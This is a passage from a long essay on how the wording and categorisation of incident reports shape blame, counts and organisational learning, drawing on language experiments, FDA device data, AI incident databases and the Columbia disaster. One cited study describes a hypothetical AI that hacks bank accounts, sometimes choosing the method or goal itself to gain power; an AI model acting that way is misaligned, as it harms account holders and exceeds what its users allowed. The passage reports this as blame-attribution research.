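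The last study used a real event. At the 2004 Super Bowl, Justin Timberlake pulled off part of Janet Jackson's costume and exposed her breast on live television, which he later called a "wardrobe malfunction". Fausey and Boroditsky had 589 people online read either that he "tore part of the bodice" or that "part of the bodice tore". Some also watched a six-second video, before or after reading. Participants who read the first wording assigned Timberlake 39% of the blame, compared with 30% for the second, and proposed an average fine 53% higher ($88,818 against $57,989). Watching the video did not detectably change the effect of the wording. However, the video couldn't show whether Timberlake meant to do it, and a log of an AI agent's commands might leave less room for interpretation.

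Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić (2022), in *Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame*, repeated the first two fire studies in English with American adults and got similar results. Croatian students who read a translation showed a smaller effect on blame and none on money. Posavec (2023), in *Uloga lingvističke agentivnosti u pripisivanju krivnje nakon slučajnih događaja*, wrote 13 new accident stories in Croatian and tested them on 462 people. The wording changed blame in four of the stories and punishment in none. Croatian may work differently from English, or the fire story may be unusually sensitive to wording. Testing the 13 stories in English would help show which explanation is right.

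Readers who respond to wording may have good reason to. In *Does Linguistic Behavior Influence Blame and Punishment?*, people watched an event and then described it, and those who thought it was intentional were more likely to use verbs with a doer. So a reader of "she toppled the candle" may be right to guess that the writer thought Mrs. Smith was careless. This also makes evidence from real trials harder to interpret. In London court records from 1674 to 1913, 65% of killing cases described with "killed" ended in a guilty verdict, compared with 56% of those described with "died", but Fausey and Boroditsky point out that people may have used the more direct verb when the defendant was guiltier. In incident reports, the verb is a poor guide to what the writer thought, because the writer may have chosen it to fit a template or satisfy a lawyer.

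Naming the person responsible can also help that person. Posavec describes an experiment by Wang and McGlone in which readers thought the behaviour less harmful and less deliberate, and the apologiser more remorseful, when the apology used agentive wording. A company that writes "our agent deleted your records" may therefore lose less goodwill than its lawyers expect, at least in an apology.

### Milder words for the same act

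Euphemism, which Bandura describes as one way people excuse harm, also affects readers who had no part in the act. In *Controlling the narrative*, Walker, Turpin and colleagues tested 1,906 US residents by replacing a harsh term in the description of an action with a milder one, such as "torture" with "enhanced interrogation". People judged the action more favourably when they read the milder term.

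The effect shrank when the description gave more detail about the action, but it did not disappear. This is probably the most useful finding for anyone who designs a report form, because a field for describing what happened to the patient weakens every euphemism, including those that a list of banned words would miss.

Readers in the study by Walker and colleagues also judged both the mild and the harsh descriptions to be largely truthful, and considered people who used them more trustworthy and moral than liars. A writer who calls a permanent impairment an "adverse outcome" is therefore unlikely to be thought dishonest, even by readers who know about the impairment.

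*Euphemism as a powerful framing device that influences moral judgments* (2024) extends the result to misconduct at work. In experiments with 3,081 people in total, euphemisms for bribery and fraud made the acts seem less severe, which reduced readers' wish to see them punished. But when readers judge an event differently under a mild term and a harsh one, the difference doesn't show which term misled them. "Enhanced interrogation" can minimise what happened, but "torture" can also exaggerate it. Similarly, a safety officer who writes that a chatbot "poisoned" a patient may be further from the facts than one who writes "medication error".

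### Police killings and traffic crashes

Much of what the public knows about AI incidents comes from the news, where wording has been easier to study on a large scale. Moreno-Medina, Ouss and colleagues (2025), in *Officer-Involved*, analysed about 200,000 American television stories about killings between 2013 and 2019. They looked for four kinds of phrasing that obscure who killed whom:

- the passive voice ("a man was killed by a police officer")
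- the passive with nobody responsible ("a man was killed")
- a noun in place of the act ("officer-involved shooting")
- a verb that needs no killer ("a man dies")

Wording that obscures who was responsible appeared at least once in 35.6% of stories about killings by police, compared with 28.8% of stories about other killings with an identified suspect. In opening sentences, such wording was 40% more common for police killings.

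They then had 2,402 people read a news story about a police killing, varying the sentence structure and whether the dead man was armed. Readers of the versions that obscured the officer's role held him less responsible, were less supportive of penalties, and gave slightly less money to an organisation that supports police reform. The effect tended to be larger when the wording hid more, and was smallest for the ordinary passive, which still mentions the officer.

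Wording affected readers' judgments less when the story mentioned a weapon. Readers apparently rely more on phrasing when they lack a fact that would help them judge the officer. In actual news coverage, though, the obscure phrasing was more common when the victim was unarmed, and also when body-camera footage existed.

News outlets may well have taken the phrasing from the police. Moreno-Medina and colleagues compared statements from six police departments with later coverage of the same shootings and found that coverage was vaguer when the police statement was vaguer. AI companies often publish the first account of their own incidents, so a company's choice of verb could pass through the news into a public database without anyone at the database choosing it.

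Goddard, Ralph and colleagues (2019), in *Does news coverage of traffic crashes affect perceived blame and preferred solutions?*, compared three ways of reporting a collision between a driver and a pedestrian. According to Hannigan (2021), in *Research* for Rutgers University, the standard version focused on the pedestrian and used the word "accident". The second focused on the driver and used "crash". The third added crash statistics and a description of the road.

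Focusing on the driver reduced the blame placed on the pedestrian by 30%, according to BikePGH's *From Victim Blaming to Solutions Media Tip Sheet* (2023). That figure needs some caution because, as Posavec notes, Goddard and colleagues didn't test their results statistically and changed several features of the text together, so nobody can tell how much the verbs contributed.

The statistics and the description of the road led readers to blame the pedestrian less and the road more, and made them more willing to support lower speed limits and different street designs. This effect came more from the extra facts than from the wording. Similarly, a report on the invented hospital case could mention the 40 other ratings that nurses corrected that month. That would probably do more than any change of verb to shift a safety committee's attention from the nurse to the AI triage tool.

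### Wording about AI

Hannigan objects to "a car hit a person" because it leaves out the driver, but makes an exception for self-driving cars. The worry with AI systems is instead that an accurate sentence about what the system did can still draw attention away from the company. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that phrases like "the AI decided" could have this effect, and calls for controlled research on what such framing does.

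There is little evidence on whether wording changes how readers judge an event. In an early experiment, *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, readers gave an AI more responsibility for a picture when the text presented it as an artist than when it presented it as an artist's tool. But the experiment concerned credit for a success, and the descriptions differed in much more than a verb.

The closest match to an incident report is a story used in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (Petersen and Almor, 2025). The 122 students in the study read about "Dr. A.I.", a medical chatbot that recommended a dangerous cure for a cold, after which several people went to hospital and one died. In one version, Dr. A.I. "made an error". In the other, the company had a more active part and the recommendation "was generated by" the chatbot.

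On a scale from 1 to 100, average responsibility ratings barely changed. The chatbot averaged 50 when it was described as the agent and 49 when it was described as an instrument, while the company averaged 72 and 69. Effects appeared only in statistical models that accounted for each student's experience with AI. In those models, when the chatbot was the agent, less experienced students held it more responsible and students in general held the company less responsible, even though the company's average rating was slightly higher in that condition. Petersen and Almor conclude that agentive language about AI is dangerous, which is a much stronger claim than their data support.

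A larger experiment suggests that describing AI in human-like language makes little or no difference to how readers assign responsibility for harm. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) analysed responses from 815 people in the US, most of whom read seven or eight pages of articles about chatbots or recommendation systems. Half of these readers got human-like language ("how they think and make the decisions they do") and half got a version without it ("the mechanisms behind them"). Before and after reading, they ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI by responsibility in short cases of harm. The finding applies to all three, with results for the two technologies combined.

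Wording about AI may still matter, because the articles were general background and participants then judged harms that the articles had not described. Hou and colleagues also gave 97 people articles about AI catastrophes. These made readers much more negative about AI's effect on society but hardly changed their rankings of users and developers, so the rankings may be difficult to shift in one sitting.

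No published experiment seems to have tested how the words companies use in incident reports affect readers' judgments. Hou and colleagues mention criticism of "hallucination" but did not test it. An inexpensive experiment could compare "the model hallucinated a dose" with "the model gave a false dose", and another could compare "misuse" with a description of what the user did.

Researchers have tested how blame shifts when the facts of an event change. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) told about 160 people in Britain and the US about an AI that hacked bank accounts. If the user had ordered the hacking, participants rated the user's blame at 87 out of 100 and the AI's at 47. If the user had only asked the AI to make money and it chose hacking by itself, they rated the user's blame at 50 and the AI's at 74. An AI that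 also chose the goal, in order to gain power, got about the same blame as one that chose only the method.

One fact about the instructions therefore changed blame for the user by 37% of the scale, while the verbs in the restaurant story changed blame for Mrs. Smith by about 14%. The studies are too different for an exact comparison, but a report that uses the word "misuse" and omits what the user asked for has probably left out the more important information. Who else is in the story also matters. When Carro and Lagnado added the developer, participants saw the user as less of a cause, but they did not see the AI as less of one.

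Readers who blame an AI may later have to blame somebody else, because a court can't make software pay. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) had 199 Americans act as jurors in cases such as a fake kidnapping and a loss of data. Of these jurors, 36% assigned some fault to the AI itself. They then learned that an AI can't legally be at fault and divided the blame again between the victim, the user and the company that deployed the system. Some of the AI's share of the blame went to the victim or the user in 27% to 73% of the cases where jurors had blamed the AI, depending on how this is calculated. The study didn't vary the wording, but its result is a good reason to describe in a report what the company did as well as what its model did.

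### Engineers and regulators

Most of these experiments used students or paid survey participants who read a short text about strangers. An engineer reading an incident report knows the system, may have the logs and can ask a colleague. A change of verb would probably affect that engineer less than it affected the participants.

The best evidence on professional readers comes from *Accident Report Interpretation* (Heraghty, Dekker and Rae, 2018). They gave 93 people at construction companies, including engineers, managers and safety advisers, one of three reports each on the same real accident. The first was the original report, lightly anonymised, which focused on human error. The second analysed the work system, and the third reproduced the accounts of the people involved word for word. Each reader proposed about three actions.

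Readers of the original report focused 28% of their proposals on the people involved, compared with 8% for readers of the systems report and 5% for readers of the collected accounts. Four proposals asked for someone to be punished, all from readers of the original. A report can shape what its readers recommend even when they have professional experience. But the three reports differed in their facts as well as their language, so the result is better evidence for keeping full accounts than for any particular wording. The sample was also small, with 31 readers per report.

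The result is also a reason for caution about using active verbs everywhere. *Language Bias in Accident Investigation*, a critique of the US Forest Service's guide for investigators, argues that the guide's active, agentive style pushes them towards blaming people. NASA's lecture *The Power and Pitfalls of Language in Accident Investigation* makes a similar argument. Neither is an experiment, but the concern is reasonable if a report uses active verbs only for the people nearest the accident.

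Access to logs would probably reduce the effect of wording, since adding detail weakened the effect of euphemisms and mentioning a weapon weakened the effect of evasive wording about the police. But logs may not remove it, because people in the Super Bowl study who saw the event for themselves were still influenced by the text. Many readers who matter, including board members, journalists, database editors and most patients, see only the report, so their position is much closer to that of the students who read about Mrs. Smith.

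### An experiment that would settle it

A decisive experiment would use people who handle incidents for a living. Researchers could recruit hospital safety staff, software engineers and regulators, and give each of them a report on the invented triage case. All the reports would describe the five-hour wait and the permanent impairment, but in one of three wordings:

- **Plain:** "The AI triage tool rated the patient low risk, and the nurse did not reassess her."
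- **Agentless:** "The patient's rating came out low, and no reassessment took place." The report mentions the tool and the nurse elsewhere.
- **Incomplete:** The same sentence, in a report that never mentions the tool or the nurse.

Comparing the plain and agentless reports would show the effect of grammar, and comparing the agentless and incomplete reports would show the effect of missing information. Earlier studies often did not separate these effects. Half the readers of each report would also receive the tool's logs and the nurses' notes.

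Readers would rate how severe the harm was and divide responsibility among the nurse, the hospital, the software company and the tool. They would then spend a fixed budget on repairs, because what an organisation fixes matters more than how annoyed its staff are. The researchers should also count how many people without the logs ask for them. If readers of the incomplete report seldom ask, its wording has prevented an investigation that might have corrected the report.

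Such an experiment would need many professionals, which may be why researchers keep testing students. Carro and Lagnado calculated that detecting an effect of half a standard deviation takes 64 people per group. If expertise and logs halved the effect, the experiment would need about 250 people per group, or 1,500 across all six.

An experiment on readers can't test the main argument for neutral wording, which is that people report less when they expect blame. To test that, a hospital system could randomly assign departments to write their internal reports in the plain or the agentless style for a year, with the same protection from punishment for both groups. Independent reviewers would search patient records for errors and check what share of them staff had reported. If that share fell in the departments with plain reports, hospitals would have a good reason to keep agentless wording for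 internal use. If it didn't, protection from punishment would be enough to keep staff reporting, and the reports could say who did what.

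## How accurately incidents are put into categories

Even if all hospitals used the same definitions, their published totals could still be wrong, because someone has to read each report and choose a category for it. Researchers usually test this step by having two people code the same reports separately and counting how often they choose the same category, which is called inter-rater agreement. It is easy to measure because nobody needs to know the right answer, but for the same reason it can't show that either coder was right.

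### Cohen's kappa

Two coders will agree on some reports by luck, especially if one category is much more common than the rest. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means that the coders agreed no more often than luck would produce.

Suppose two coders read the same 100 reports and each marks 20 of them "injury". If they chose at random, they would both pick "injury" for 4% of the reports (0.2 × 0.2) and both pick "no injury" for 64% (0.8 × 0.8), so chance agreement is 0.68. If they actually agree on 84 reports, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or 0.5. Despite this 84% agreement, only 12 reports are marked "injury" by both coders, so 8 of the 20 injuries on each coder's list are missing from the other's.

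The gap between percentage agreement and kappa can be much wider when harm is rare. In *The incidence of avoidable healthcare-associated harm in prisons in England*, GPs agreed with each other on whether there was avoidable harm in 92.9% of 3,447 cases, but kappa was only 0.12. Calculated from those figures, agreement by chance alone would have been about 92%. The GPs agreed with the research team less often, in 69% of 335 cases, but kappa was higher, at 0.37. The GPs often reported harm where the research team saw poor care that had caused no harm.

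### Agreement about harm

People seem to agree more easily on what kind of event happened than on how badly it hurt someone. In *A Comprehensive Overview of Medical Error in Hospitals*, two researchers sorted reports by type of incident, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.73. Kappa assumes that each item belongs to one category, so they counted only the first category given to each report. This makes kappa awkward for testing a scheme that allows several categories per report.

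*Differences in the perception of harm assessment among nurses* found that nurses in Korea agreed little on the degree of harm, with a kappa-style score of 0.21. Two earlier studies that used AHRQ's harm scale had found 0.45 and 0.48. The Korean researchers suggest that agreement was low because the ratings were subjective and the nurses had little practice, since the country's reporting system started in 2015. Inexperience can't fully explain the low agreement, because the participants in the study that found 0.48 had also worked for five years or less.

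*Getting the whole story* reported better agreement, with a weighted kappa of 0.63 for the level of harm in 101 reports from patients' complaints. But a weighted kappa treats a disagreement between neighbouring grades as less serious than one between distant grades, and the study left out reports with too little information about harm. Those may well be the hardest reports to code.

### Agreement about causes

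Aviation researchers have tested how consistently people classify the causes of accidents. The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) sorts the human causes of an accident into 19 categories, from a pilot's own errors up to decisions by senior managers. *Evaluating the Reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, by Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell, reviewed 14 papers from 2001 to 2014, most of which reported acceptable agreement. Wiegmann and Shappell created HFACS, so they had an interest in finding it reliable.

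Burnham, of the US Air Force Safety Center, disputed their conclusion, writing that only three studies had specifically tested whether different people using HFACS assign the same codes, and that two had found it unreliable. He added that the Air Force had stopped coding its less serious ground accidents in October 2015 because the Defense Department's version of the scheme was unreliable. That version adds 147 detailed codes, so coders have many more ways to disagree.

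Ergai, Cohen and colleagues (2016) came to the opposite conclusion in *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, finding that the scheme was reliable. They asked 125 safety professionals from two-day HFACS workshops to classify 95 causes of real accidents, five for each category. However, they supplied the causes, whereas an investigator has to work them out first. Two investigators who would both put fatigue in the same category may still disagree about whether the pilot was tired.

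Analysts also agreed fairly well when they applied HFACS to observations from operating theatres. In Cohen, Wiegmann and colleagues' *Coding Human Factors Observations in Surgery*, three trained analysts reached kappas of 0.635 and 0.642 in two studies. So trained people can probably apply HFACS consistently once somebody has described the causes for them, but there is much weaker evidence that ordinary investigators will agree on how to classify a whole accident.

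### Random errors and errors in one direction

A low kappa shows that coders are inconsistent, but inconsistency is not always the worst problem. Suppose a regulator receives 1,000 reports a year, and the number that involve a real injury doubles from 100 to 200. If coders mislabel a random tenth of the reports, they will count 180 injuries in the first year, because they miss 10 real injuries but add 90 false ones from the 900 harmless events. In the second year they will count 260, so the recorded rise is 44% instead of 100%.

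Now suppose the coders never invent an injury but miss 17% of the real ones. They will count 83 in the first year and 166 in the second. The regulator can still see that injuries doubled, but the totals leave out 17 injured people in the first year and 34 in the second. If the share the coders miss changes, perhaps because companies start describing injuries more vaguely, the trend will be wrong too.

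Kappa can't detect an error that both coders make. In the invented hospital case, two coders who read only the report that lists staff error as the cause would both leave out the AI triage tool and agree perfectly. Errors are also more likely to lean toward milder categories when the person choosing the category would benefit from a milder one. Medical device reports are a good place to look for such errors, because manufacturers write most of the reports.

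### Deaths in categories other than death

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps reports of problems with medical devices in a public database called MAUDE. Whoever submits a report classifies the event as a death, an injury, a malfunction or something else. If the device may have contributed to a patient's death, or if the cause of death is unknown, the reporter is supposed to choose "death".

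Lalani and colleagues (2021), in *Reporting of Death in US Food and Drug Administration Medical Device Adverse Event Reports*, checked whether reporters classified deaths as deaths. They used software to search the narratives of reports from the end of 1991 to April 2020 for phrases such as "patient expired". The software picked out 290,141 reports that seemed to involve a death or serious injury. Reporters had classified 151,145 of these as deaths and put the rest in another category or none.

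The researchers then read a random sample of 1,000 reports that were not in the death category and found that 23% described a patient who had died, which scales up to about 31,552 reports. So 17% of all the deaths in the narratives were in a category other than death.

The FDA disagrees with part of this. Its *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* explains that a report can mention a death without belonging in the death category, if the reporter doesn't believe the device was or may have been a factor. This objection is reasonable, because the device with the most reports in the study was a pump for people with failing hearts, who can die even when the pump works perfectly.

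Some of those choices were correct, so the 17% doesn't measure how many deaths reporters miscoded. The study also didn't check how many of the 151,145 reports in the death category belonged there, so it can't show whether that total is too low or too high. Nor could it find deaths that the narratives left out. Still, reporters are supposed to choose "death" when they don't know the cause, so it's unlikely that they were right in nearly all 31,552 cases.

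A report's category may affect how closely anyone reads it. Lalani and colleagues write that death is the only category in which the FDA routinely reviews every report, but the FDA told MedTech Dive, a trade news site, that it reviews all reports. About 150,000 reports were arriving each month in 2021, up from about 65,000 in 2014, according to one of the study's authors, whose company made the search software. Even if the FDA looks at them all, it seems unlikely that a physician reads each malfunction report as carefully as a report of a death.

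MedTech Dive also notes that manufacturers submitted more than 95% of the reports, which the researchers considered a possible conflict of interest. This is consistent with most errors running in one direction, but doesn't prove it.

### Reports the public couldn't see

For about two decades, the FDA let some manufacturers leave individual reports out of the public database. Under "alternative summary reporting", a manufacturer could apply for an exemption for well-known problems with a particular device and send the FDA a quarterly summary instead. The FDA granted 108 exemptions. When it ended the programme in June 2019, Shuren explained in *Statement on agency’s efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting* that the exemptions were meant to let FDA staff concentrate on new or poorly understood risks.

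In KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices*, a former FDA official said that about 15 people were reviewing thousands of reports a month, many of them nearly identical. Spreadsheets made it easier to notice a sudden rise in reports, but doctors outside the FDA couldn't see them, and many didn't know they existed. A surgeon whose stapler locked up during an operation searched the public database and found nothing. When he surveyed leading surgeons, more than two-thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had.

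In 2016 the public database received 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions, while nearly 10,000 malfunction reports went into the hidden one. Someone who categorized every public report correctly would still have missed more than 99% of the total.

The FDA then released the old data. KFF Health News' *Five Things We Found In The FDA's Hidden Device Database* counted 5.7 million incidents, using report identification numbers to remove duplicates. ICIJ's *FDA releases vast trove of hidden medical device injury and malfunction reports* put the figure at more than 6 million. The files included 176 deaths, although the programme's rules allowed deaths only for certain older heart valves. Fifty-nine of the deaths should not have been there, and only eight of those 59 appeared to have later corrections. The FDA pointed out that ineligible deaths made up 0.001% of the reports, but the programme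 existed to save staff from reading individual reports of familiar problems, so a death among them could easily go unnoticed.

Even public summaries can distort a count. Under a separate exemption for injuries alleged in lawsuits, makers of pelvic mesh could file one "injury" report with as many as 1,175 patients in an attached spreadsheet. Someone counting records would count that as one injury. MAUDE now has a field for the number of events in each report, which solves the problem for researchers who know to use it.

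Manufacturers can still summarise malfunctions for more than 5,600 types of device under a newer programme, which excludes deaths and serious injuries. This makes the original choice of category very important, because an injury that a manufacturer wrongly codes as a malfunction could be counted in a quarterly total with no individual narrative to check later.

### Reports about AI devices

In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) collected 943 reports about AI devices from 2010 to 2023. Manufacturers and other reporters had coded 91% of them as malfunctions, compared with 77% of reports about devices without AI. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* later reported 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and 1 death.

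These figures don't show that AI devices cause less harm. More than 98% of the reports that Babic and colleagues found came from fewer than five devices, mainly a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor. Misidentifying a microbe can be life-threatening if a doctor prescribes the wrong treatment as a result, but the reports seldom show what happened to the patient. Another device failed to send emergency alerts about patients' heart rates to the right people. There are only two reports about it, both in the malfunction category.

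Much of the other information is missing too. None of the 943 reports includes the location of the event, and 32% have no date. In 73%, there is no indication of whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43% for devices in general.

Babic and colleagues found that some errors made AI look more harmful and others made it look less harmful. The two reports in the death category were both about the glucose monitor. In one, the caller later said that her husband's death had nothing to do with the device, and in the other there was no sign that the device was involved. Many events categorized as malfunctions were user mistakes, such as a man testing his blood with expired strips.

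One of Babic and colleagues' examples of inaccurate coding is less convincing. A heart analysis product gave a patient a negative result, and the patient later had serious chest pain and needed urgent treatment. The company coded this as an injury, then found that an analyst had made the mistake, not the software. Babic and colleagues therefore consider "injury" inaccurate. But FDA rules count user error among the possible factors in a reportable event, and the patient was just as ill whoever made the mistake. If coders remove the injury label whenever they decide that a person was at fault, their judgments about cause will change the number of injuries counted.

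Some failures can't be categorized correctly from a single report. Suppose a device estimates an 80% chance of a disease for each of 100 patients, but only 30 have it. Something is clearly wrong with the device, yet the 80% might have been a fair estimate for any one healthy patient, so no individual doctor would have grounds to report a malfunction.

The newest large study, *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* (2026), tests whether a language model can improve the codes. Li, He and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 the narratives of 1,841 reports about AI devices and the FDA's coding instructions, but not the manufacturers' codes. The model's event type differed from the manufacturer's in 119 reports. Human annotators then reviewed a sample of disagreements without knowing which codes came from the model. When they had a preference, they chose the model's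 event type 88% of the time. Annotators agreed with each other on event type 81% of the time.

Six of the 119 disagreements involved deaths, and four annotators read all six. In one, a stroke patient who couldn't understand instructions vomited and stopped breathing inside an MRI scanner, where the camera's position hid her distress from staff. The manufacturer had coded her death as an injury, but the model coded it as a death, and all four annotators agreed with the model. In the other five, the model changed the code from death to malfunction, and the annotators unanimously supported three of those changes. The few known errors about deaths among AI devices therefore mostly exaggerate the harm, but there are far too few to weigh against the thousands of cases in Lalani and colleagues' study.

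The FDA offers 487 codes for what went wrong with a device, and here the model's codes differed much more from the manufacturers'. For one ultrasound system, manufacturers often used "poor quality image" and the model assigned "defective component". Both were accurate, because a faulty probe had spoiled the image. An analyst using the manufacturers' codes might suspect the software, while one using the model's codes would look at the hardware.

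GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, and newer models would probably code these reports better. But no model can recover an injury that the manufacturer left out of the narrative, and the annotators could not catch such omissions either, because they judged the codes against the same narratives. It is also hard for a model to find every relevant report. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* points out that the standard names for medical devices have no codes specific to AI, so its researchers had to screen reports partly by hand.

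### Coding in the AI incident databases

CSET had two annotators classify each incident independently. Other annotators reviewed the results, and CSET checked a random selection before publication. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0*, which describes this procedure, gives no kappa (a measure of agreement between annotators) and includes a request for readers to report mistakes. The procedure should catch careless mistakes, but it can't catch errors in the instructions given to annotators.

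CSET's field for whether anyone died may contain errors that agreement between annotators would not reveal. Annotators mark the field "false" if there is no evidence that lives were lost, and 92 of the 100 labeled incidents are "false". If someone died but no journalist discovered it, two careful annotators would both choose "false", and their agreement would make the label look reliable. Annotators can also choose "unclear", but the definition of "false" leaves few cases where it would apply.

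Jiao and colleagues measured agreement in their study of children. Their figures are similar to the better results from healthcare, but cover only one specialised scheme.

MIT says the classifications by its tracker's language model match the consensus of human experts about as closely as two independent experts' classifications match each other. A paper with the figures is forthcoming. If the claim is correct, the model is a reasonable substitute for a second human coder.

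A model can meet MIT's standard and still be less accurate than the experts it is compared with. Suppose that two experts are each right about a yes-or-no label 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. They will agree 68% of the time, because they are both right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time. A model would then meet the standard by matching the experts' consensus 68% of the time. If that consensus is always right, the model is right only 68% of the time. The standard is also easy to meet when experts agree as poorly as the Korean nurses did.

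An overall figure also doesn't show how accurately the model classifies incidents in rare categories. Most incidents involve no death, so a model could miss half the deaths in a database and its average agreement with experts would hardly change.

The AI Incident Database reported spot-checks from April 2025, which suggested that the tracker's severity ratings differed from a human's by one or two points for about 20% of incidents. These differences were more common for harms that depend on interpretation than for harms that people can count. The 20% figure doesn't separate ratings that were too low, which could hide harm, from ratings that were too high.

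The tracker's design could itself cause errors that lean in one direction. The model rates severity from its own structured list of harms, without the commentary in the original reports, because that commentary had contributed to mistakes. If the model omits an injury from the list, the severity rating can't take it into account. The tool also used the latest version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, so a change in the figures could come from a new version of the model, unless MIT relabels the old incidents at the same time.

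### Checking codes against what happened

All of these studies compare one reading of a report with another. To determine how much harm the categories hide, researchers would have to find out what happened without relying on the report, as the US health department's inspector general did for hospitals.

A similar study of AI incidents could start with a random sample that included many events coded as harmless. Investigators would use medical records, system logs and interviews with the people affected to find out who was hurt. They would then compare their findings with the codes chosen by the company, by two trained coders and by a language model, none of whom would have seen those findings. The study should report more than a single kappa, showing for each category how many real injuries were put in a different category and how many coded injuries weren't real.

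With 100 confirmed injuries, the study could estimate a miss rate of 17% to within about 7 percentage points. If one incident in ten involved an injury, investigators would need to look into about 1,000 incidents to find that many, which would be expensive but would not need repeating every year. Li and colleagues describe statistical methods that use a small set of carefully checked cases to correct the totals from a large set of machine labels.

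The comparison would also show where to spend money next. If the trained coders and the model found injuries that the company had coded as malfunctions, a regulator could find more of them by relabelling old reports, which is now cheap. If everyone working from the reports missed the same injured people, better coding wouldn't help, and the regulator would have to change what companies must record.

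## How a category decides what an organisation learns

A wrong category can do harm long before anyone counts the reports in each category. In many organisations, the category determines which department receives a report, what procedure that department follows and how soon it must respond. If a category has no procedure, the organisation may never study the event, even if the report describes it accurately.

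In the invented hospital case, the label "staff error" led to retraining for nurses. If the hospital had called the event a device malfunction, the report would have gone to the equipment engineers, who could have rerun old cases through the AI triage tool. They would have been much more likely to discover that it underrates a certain kind of patient. The head of nursing is just as capable, but she could arrange retraining without looking at the software.

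Researchers and official investigators have documented this process in a hospital pharmacy, in the Space Shuttle programme and at Boeing. People died in both aerospace cases, and how much the categories contributed is debatable.

### A hospital pharmacy

In a study published in 2004, researchers held 86 interviews with staff and administrators at a teaching hospital, including 36 in its pharmacy, about how the hospital monitored the safety of its medicines. They found that the category given to a medication error could change people's reasons for reporting it and could help or hinder later analysis. Some routines that helped the pharmacy learn also reduced how much information about errors reached the rest of the hospital.

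This can happen with the label "pharmacy intervention", which is used when a pharmacist spots a problem with a prescription and gets it changed. Suppose a doctor prescribes a drug to which the patient is allergic, and the pharmacist catches it. If the pharmacist reports a medication error, the event belongs in the hospital's error statistics as a colleague's mistake. The pharmacist has an obvious reason to call it a pharmacy intervention instead, because that makes it evidence of good work. The pharmacy can still study which prescriptions it keeps having to correct, but the hospital's safety committee may never hear about the event, so it can't ask why the doctor didn't see the allergy. And if the pharmacist thinks that a mistake caught in time isn't an event at all, nobody will count it.

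Interviews at one hospital can show how staff classify errors, but not how many errors are missed as a result. A project described by the European Association of Hospital Pharmacists gives some idea of the number. One hospital's reporting tool contained 756 events labelled as medication errors. Pharmacists searched the free text of other reports and found 305 more that staff had not reported as medication-related, so 29% of the 1,061 medication errors had not been labelled as such.

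A category can prevent learning by being too narrow as well as by being wrong. The hospital had spread the 756 labelled errors over 65 activities, or about 12 each, which is too few to show much of a pattern. The pharmacists regrouped all 1,061 errors under eight activities and found that preparing medicines accounted for the largest share, at 19%.

### Foam on the Space Shuttle

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the space shuttle Columbia during launch and made a hole in the left wing. The shuttle broke up on its return 16 days later, killing all seven astronauts. NASA had known about falling foam for over 20 years, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) explains how the agency came to treat it as routine.

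NASA's original design rules did not allow the tank to shed debris that could endanger the shuttle, whose heat-resistant tiles were so delicate that a thumbnail could mark them. But debris damaged the shuttle on every flight. After the first flight, in 1981, NASA replaced more than 300 tiles, and engineers said they would have struggled to approve the launch if they had known what would happen.

Some of the largest pieces came from the left bipod ramp, a wedge of foam near the point where the tank joins the shuttle. When NASA first noticed a loss there, in 1983, it declared an "In-Flight Anomaly". Under this label, a specific part of NASA had to resolve the problem before the next launch or prove that it didn't threaten the vehicle or crew. NASA repaired the damaged tiles and closed the anomaly. The paperwork did not mention fixing the foam, which had caused the damage.

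Over the next decade, NASA's staff began to use milder labels for foam strikes, including "turnaround issue", meaning damage to repair between flights. Three of the labels had formal definitions, and foam did not really meet any of them:

| Label | NASA's definition | What NASA knew or could have found out |
|---|---|---|
| In family | A problem that NASA has experienced, analysed and understood before | NASA had plenty of experience of foam loss but did not understand its causes |
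| Accepted risk | A known threat that NASA understands, can't eliminate and considers unlikely to recur | Foam came off the left bipod ramp on about 10% of flights |
| No safety-of-flight issue | A known circumstance that NASA understands and that poses no threat to crew or vehicle | A strike in 1992 caused the largest area of tile damage in the shuttle's history |

Two NASA offices classified that 1992 strike differently. One called it an accepted risk, which implies there was a danger, and the other said it was not a safety issue. The next flight could go ahead under either label, so nobody had to settle which was right.

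In October 2002, a chunk of foam from the same ramp gouged part of a booster rocket. NASA's photo analysts recommended classifying the foam loss as another In-Flight Anomaly. Shuttle managers instead assigned the tank's engineers an "action", a task to find the cause and propose a remedy. This was the first time NASA had noticed foam loss from the ramp and not called it an anomaly.

Changing the October strike's label from anomaly to action meant that NASA no longer had to deal with it before the next launch, planned for 10 November. The action was due on 5 December, and managers later postponed it until after Columbia's flight. The change also took the strike off the agenda for Columbia's pre-launch review, because programme rules did not require managers to discuss an open action there. The documents from that review don't mention the strike.

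After foam hit the shuttle Columbia, mission managers put the strike in an existing category, "turnaround issue", and did not pursue a request for images of the damage, according to Quality Magazine. In 1988, when debris from a booster hit the shuttle Atlantis, Mission Control had the crew inspect the damage with a camera on the robotic arm the day after launch. Columbia wasn't carrying an arm, but its managers also declined to ask for pictures from elsewhere.

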